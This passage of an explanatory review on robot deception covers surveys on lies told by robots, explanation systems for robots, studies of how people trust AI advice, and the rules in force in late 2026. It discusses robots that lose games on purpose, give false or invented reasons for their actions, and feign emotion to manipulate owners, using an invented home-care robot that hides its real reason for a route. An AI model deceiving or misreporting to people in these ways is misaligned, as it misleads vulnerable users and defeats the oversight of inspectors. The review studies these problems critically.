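Most answers were against deception when a mistake could injure someone. Opponents of the pill-sorting lie most often said an error could be fatal. Those who opposed the swimming lie also feared the child would stop trusting teachers or robots. Opinion about the games was more divided. Supporters said the player would have fun and little was at stake, while some opponents called it patronising to let an older person win.

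People were more willing to deceive a child than an older adult when the learner in a risky situation was calm and doing well. In the text survey about robots, 29% would deceive only the child, and 6% only the older adult. The other two surveys showed the same pattern. When the learner was frustrated, the difference was not significant. In the games, age mostly made no clear difference.

Melo Cruz and colleagues warn against attributing these results only to risk or age, because the scenarios differ in other ways. The child discovers the lie on entering the water, while the older adult may never discover it, so people may have been reacting to the difference between swimming and taking pills. Each person also answered several questions about the same situation, and the tests for risk treated those answers as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

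The researchers conclude that people judge deception by robots and by humans similarly. The figures for the child's game, 71% for a human and 51% for a robot, fit that conclusion poorly.

Designers can learn from such surveys which lies would cause outrage, and why. They can also learn what people expect from a robot, which matters in any account of deception based on expectations. If everyone expected a robot to let children win, a parent would have little reason to complain when it did. But opinions may change with experience. Cox and colleagues cite research in nursing homes where people worried that residents would mistake robot pets for real animals, but most became comfortable with the robots after seeing them in use.

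Majority approval does not make a lie right, and few of the people who approved of these lies were people who would be told them. The respondents were about 40 on average, and they knew the truth in every story. A 70-year-old who discovers that her robot has been losing games on purpose may feel insulted even if 60% of strangers approve. Opinion on the games was so evenly divided that a robot cannot infer from the survey what a particular player wants, but it could ask her before the first game whether she wants it to play its best.

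## How can a robot inform people without misleading them, and what do the rules require?

A company that forbids its robot to lie must still decide what the robot should say when the woman in the invented example asks about the garden corridor. To answer honestly, the robot needs a record of what produced the choice, and it must put that record into words she can understand and use.

### Tying the words to a record

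*HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) presents explanation software for a TIAGo home-assistance robot. The robot has separate modules for planning, navigation, speech, asking people for help and recommending pizzas, each with its own explainer. When someone asks a question, a selector checks whether any step of the last task failed. If one did, the selector calls the explainer for that step. Otherwise, an LLM picks the explainer that best fits the question.

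The researchers staged 20 situations, such as an obstacle in the robot's way or a charger still plugged in, and collected 180 explanations from each of three systems. They counted an explanation as accurate if it named the real cause and contained nothing false. HEXAR's explanations were accurate 93% of the time, compared with 66% for a single LLM that read all the logs. A third system ran every explainer and merged the answers. It named the real cause almost as often as HEXAR (92% against 97%), but 32% of its explanations contained something false, compared with 7% of HEXAR's. When someone asked why the robot had not brought a coffee, the third system correctly said that charging had disabled navigation, then wrongly added that the robot had planned to skip the kitchen.

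Three of the researchers judged the explanations without knowing which system had produced each one, and no users took part. They had built the explainers for this robot, knowing its likely faults. HEXAR also depends on the robot having recorded the real cause.

*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relations from which software can draw logical conclusions. A person and a robot arm inspected trays of computer drives 18 times, and the software compared every pair of runs by cost, duration and number of tasks. Its most detailed comparisons averaged 1,789 words, or about twelve minutes of speech. An LLM cut the average to 132 words, or less than a minute.

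To check that the meaning was unchanged, the researchers compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. This measure ignores word order, so it scores "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" as identical. A safer check would turn the LLM's sentences back into separate facts and look each one up in the knowledge base.

The answer about the garden corridor would pass even that check, because the corridor is the shorter way. The knowledge base would also have to record which facts the planner used.

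### Stating uncertainty and limits

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot arm that asks people to demonstrate a task and names the features it is unsure about, so they don't have to infer these from its mistakes. The home-care robot could similarly say, "Your pillbox hasn't opened since noon, but I can't see the spare packet." The woman would then know what to check, which she wouldn't learn from a general warning that robots make mistakes.

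Admitting uncertainty does not always make people more careful. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge on screen whether a set of words contained a given theme. Some had help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. The researchers measured how much evidence people needed before they said yes:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that people accepted, F is the share of false ones they accepted, and z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. A lower c means people accept a theme on less evidence. Compared with no help, a bare recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty lowered it by 0.34. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, and people who knew more about the task were no less affected.

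The experiment did not separate the signs of uncertainty from the explanation, so either could have caused the larger drop. People without help were very reluctant to say yes, so a lower threshold was not necessarily a mistake. The lower threshold matters when a wrong yes is the more dangerous error, as when the woman wrongly agrees that she has missed a pill.

### Giving options instead of advice

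In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) imagines two friends: Bluster, who always tells you what to do and defends that advice, and Prudence, who asks what you have in mind and gives evidence for and against it. Miller thinks most explainable AI resembles Bluster and proposes "evaluative AI", which gives evidence about each option and need not recommend one. In a study Miller cites, the trainee anaesthetists who formed an early hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

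Masters and colleagues reach a similar position in the guidelines they drew from their misleading route advisers:

1. Present only relevant information.
2. Help users compare the options for themselves.
3. Keep humanlike qualities to a minimum, and remind users that the system is not a friend.
4. Make the origin of a decision, with the full data, available on demand.

They also want a standard format, so people can notice when something is missing. Suppose the invented hospital robot had to state the travel time, the state of the floor and any other purpose for each corridor. To hide the photographs, its owner would have to enter "none" under other purposes, and an inspector could find that false statement more easily than an omission. But whoever designs the format decides what it includes, and the adviser that followed the guidelines still persuaded some people to choose a worse route.

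One way to supply evidence for and against an option is to calculate its weight. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence x:

weight of evidence = log [P(x | h) ÷ P(x | not h)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. In this example, the hypothesis is that the woman has not taken her pill, and the probabilities are invented. The pillbox stays shut 90% of the time when she has missed a pill and 30% of the time when she has taken one, because she sometimes uses the spare packet. Its staying shut therefore has a weight of log 3, or +1.10. The kitchen tap ran at two o'clock, which happens 20% of the time when she misses a pill and 80% of the time when she takes one, so its weight is log 0.25, or −1.39. If the two signs are independent, the total is −0.29, which slightly favours the view that she took it. A robot that mentioned only the pillbox would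 encourage her to take a second dose. A better report would give both signs and tell her to check the spare packet before taking anything.

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested this method with 302 people, who judged on screen whether houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI model misjudged half of the houses. People who saw its recommendation and the evidence for it gave the same answer as the model in 74% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 53% for people who saw evidence about all three prices and no recommendation. The second group also differed from the model more often when it was right, in 24% of cases compared with 18%, but took no longer over the task.

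The benefit of withholding a recommendation depends on how reliable the system is. If the same rates held for a better model that was right more than about three-quarters of the time, withholding its recommendation would prevent more right answers than wrong ones. The method also fails when the evidence is misleading. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and everyone who saw it chose medium, but the actual price was high.

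Miller accepts that weighing evidence takes more effort and that people may ignore it. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold as people who had no help, but they spent 48.5 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who got only a recommendation. Miller suggests the approach for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider. When there isn't time, such as when a robot detects a fire, the robot should just tell people to leave.

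### Detail on request and visible signs

A robot's explanation can omit important information or obscure it with too much detail. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), people rated explanations of a household robot's unexpected actions. An explanation that only named the action averaged 1.5 for usefulness, while one that gave the key circumstances plus a redundant action averaged 4.1. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) cites research in which offering several levels of explanation improved people's understanding.

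The woman's robot might therefore begin, "My wheels slip on the carpet, so I avoid that corridor," then offer to say more. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) advises designers to ask who needs an explanation, what they need explained and how to deliver it. The woman needs to know whether the robot can reach her if she falls, an engineer needs the wheel data, and an inspector needs to compare the robot's answer with its log.

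Offering details on request helps only people who know what to ask. A nurse, for example, will not ask about photographs she doesn't know exist. The robot's first answer should therefore include anything that would probably change the listener's decision.

A robot should show a visible sign when it is recording or being controlled remotely, such as the coloured rings of light on 1X's NEO. Visitors may not know what the lights mean, so the robot should also tell anyone new in the room that it is recording or under remote control. If software controls the light, a fault or a hacker could leave it off while the camera records. Engineers can reduce that risk by wiring the light to the camera's power supply. A lens cover is easier to understand, especially for someone who has forgotten what the light means, but it does not stop a microphone from recording.

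### Testing an explanation before release

Researchers often compare explanations by asking people how much they like each one. For example, *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) used ratings of satisfaction and trust, and the design that balanced detail and clarity was rated highest. Such ratings help a designer find explanations that people will listen to, but people can also like explanations that mislead them, as the misleading route advisers showed.

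A more demanding test is whether people can predict what the system will do next. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people a yes-or-no question and an LLM's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to an altered question. They did this first without the LLM's explanation and then with it. The benefit of the explanation is the difference in accuracy:

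gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

A negative gain means the explanation misled people. The explanations generally helped, but the size of the gain depended strongly on how the researchers had altered the questions. A company could therefore make its explanations look good by choosing questions that favor them, which is a reason to let someone else choose the questions.

Testers could show people the woman's robot taking the garden corridor, give them the robot's reason, and then change one detail. They could ask which way the robot would go if someone removed the carpet, or if the woman fell and the carpeted corridor was the quicker way to reach her. People who heard "this way is shorter" will get the second question wrong.

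Testers should also ask questions that the explanation doesn't answer, to find out whether people apply it too broadly. Someone who has heard about the carpet can't tell from that whether the robot can cross wet tiles, so "I can't tell" should be one of the possible answers. Hong and Roth measured a related error, the assumption that the system will give the same answer again.

The last test is whether people still reject wrong advice. Suppose a company tries two versions of its robot's pillbox report on 100 people each. Each person judges 20 reports, 15 right and five wrong. A clue in the room, such as an open spare packet, shows whether each report is right. These numbers are invented.

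| Result | Plain report | Friendly report with a fluent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Right reports accepted | 1,200 of 1,500 (80%) | 1,425 of 1,500 (95%) |
| Wrong reports rejected | 350 of 500 (70%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| All correct judgements | 1,550 of 2,000 (77.5%) | 1,575 of 2,000 (78.8%) |

The friendly version scores higher on satisfaction and slightly higher on overall accuracy, but people catch fewer than half as many errors with it as with the plain version. In Benk and Miller's formula, where H is the share of right reports accepted and F is the share of wrong ones accepted, c falls from −0.16 to −1.08. If accepting a wrong report does ten times as much harm as doubting a right one, total harm is 150 × 10 + 300 = 1,800 for the plain version and 350 × 10 + 75 = 3,575 for the friendly one.

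None of these tests shows whether the robot used the reason it gave, so engineers have to check faithfulness separately, for example by removing the stated reason in a simulation to see whether the robot's choice changes. The experiments by Le, Benk, Hong and their colleagues all took place on screens, so a company should also run its tests with the robot in the room. The participants should be similar to its customers in age and memory.

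### The rules in December 2026

The British principles that Sorell and Draper criticised came from a 2010 workshop organised by two research councils, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. The fourth principle, which has no legal force, prohibits deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users, describes robots as manufactured artefacts, and requires their machine nature to be transparent. A version for the general public applies this to "the illusion of emotions and intent". A robot that pleads with a lonely owner to buy an upgrade would violate the principle, but one that only says it is glad to see her might not.

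IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. At level 3, a user can ask for a brief, immediate explanation of what the system has just done. At level 4, the user can also ask what it would do in a given situation, so the woman could find out which way her robot would come if she fell. The standard's definition of transparency requires information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, so an answer about distance would not meet it if distance had not affected what the robot did.

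The European Union's AI Act has banned certain deceptive techniques since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must also take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and significant harm must follow or be reasonably likely. A neighbouring ban covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age or disability, subject to the same harm requirement. A robot that feigned despair to get its owner's savings could fall under either ban. A robot that gave a false reason for choosing a corridor normally would not, and the word "purposefully" makes it doubtful that the first ban covers reasons an LLM invents by accident.

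Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). A 2026 amendment gave providers of older systems until 2 December to mark AI-generated content, but *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that it did not delay the Article 50(1) duty.

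That duty applies to physical robots, and the law firm Gleiss Lutz lists care robots and robotic companion pets among the systems covered. The duty has an exception for cases where the use of AI is obvious, but Mondaq's *Is It A Bot?* reports that the Commission's guidelines do not extend this exception to a robotic pet designed to mimic contact with a real animal. Mondaq's *Using AI In Your Business?* adds that the notice must be plain and come at first contact, and that providers should repeat or reinforce it for groups such as children and older people. AI agents must also disclose whom they are acting for, which partly answers Danaher's question about whose motives a robot's signals serve.

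Once the woman knows that her robot uses AI, Article 50(1) does not forbid the robot from saying it missed her or require its explanations to be faithful. The article also does not require a company to disclose that a person is controlling a robot, which guests at Tesla's party did not know. A separate part of Article 50 requires notice when a system analyses people's emotions, but it does not cover emotions the robot pretends to have. Secret filming falls mainly under data protection law.

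California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. It defines them as AI systems with a natural-language interface that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over repeated interactions. The definition does not require a screen, so a talking companion robot probably qualifies. Lovot probably does not, because it cannot speak. The law exempts simple voice-controlled speakers unless they sustain a relationship or are likely to provoke emotional responses.

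The operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. Few people would mistake a metre-high robot with painted eyes for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always tell them that they are talking to an AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours during continuing use. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and anyone injured by a violation can sue.

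| Rule | Physical robots | Simulated emotion | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK fourth principle (guidance) | Yes | If it exploits vulnerable users | Only if part of a deceptive, exploitative design |
| IEEE 7001 (voluntary) | Yes | No specific limit | Yes, through its definition of transparency |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) (law) | Yes | Only if it meets the tests for distortion and harm | Only if they meet the same tests |
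| AI Act, Article 50(1) (law) | Yes, if they use AI and interact with people | Allowed, with disclosure of the AI | No |
| California SB 243 (law) | Probably, if they talk and act as companions | Allowed, with disclosure in some cases | No |

In the European Union, the care company could therefore meet its Article 50(1) duty by having the robot state plainly, and repeat when necessary, that it is an AI system working for the company. The robot could still tell the woman that it takes the garden corridor because it is shorter. If she fell and waited for it to come along the carpeted one, her family might have a claim under ordinary product liability or consumer law. But they would have to show that the explanation contributed to the harm, which would be hard without a log of what the planner had used.
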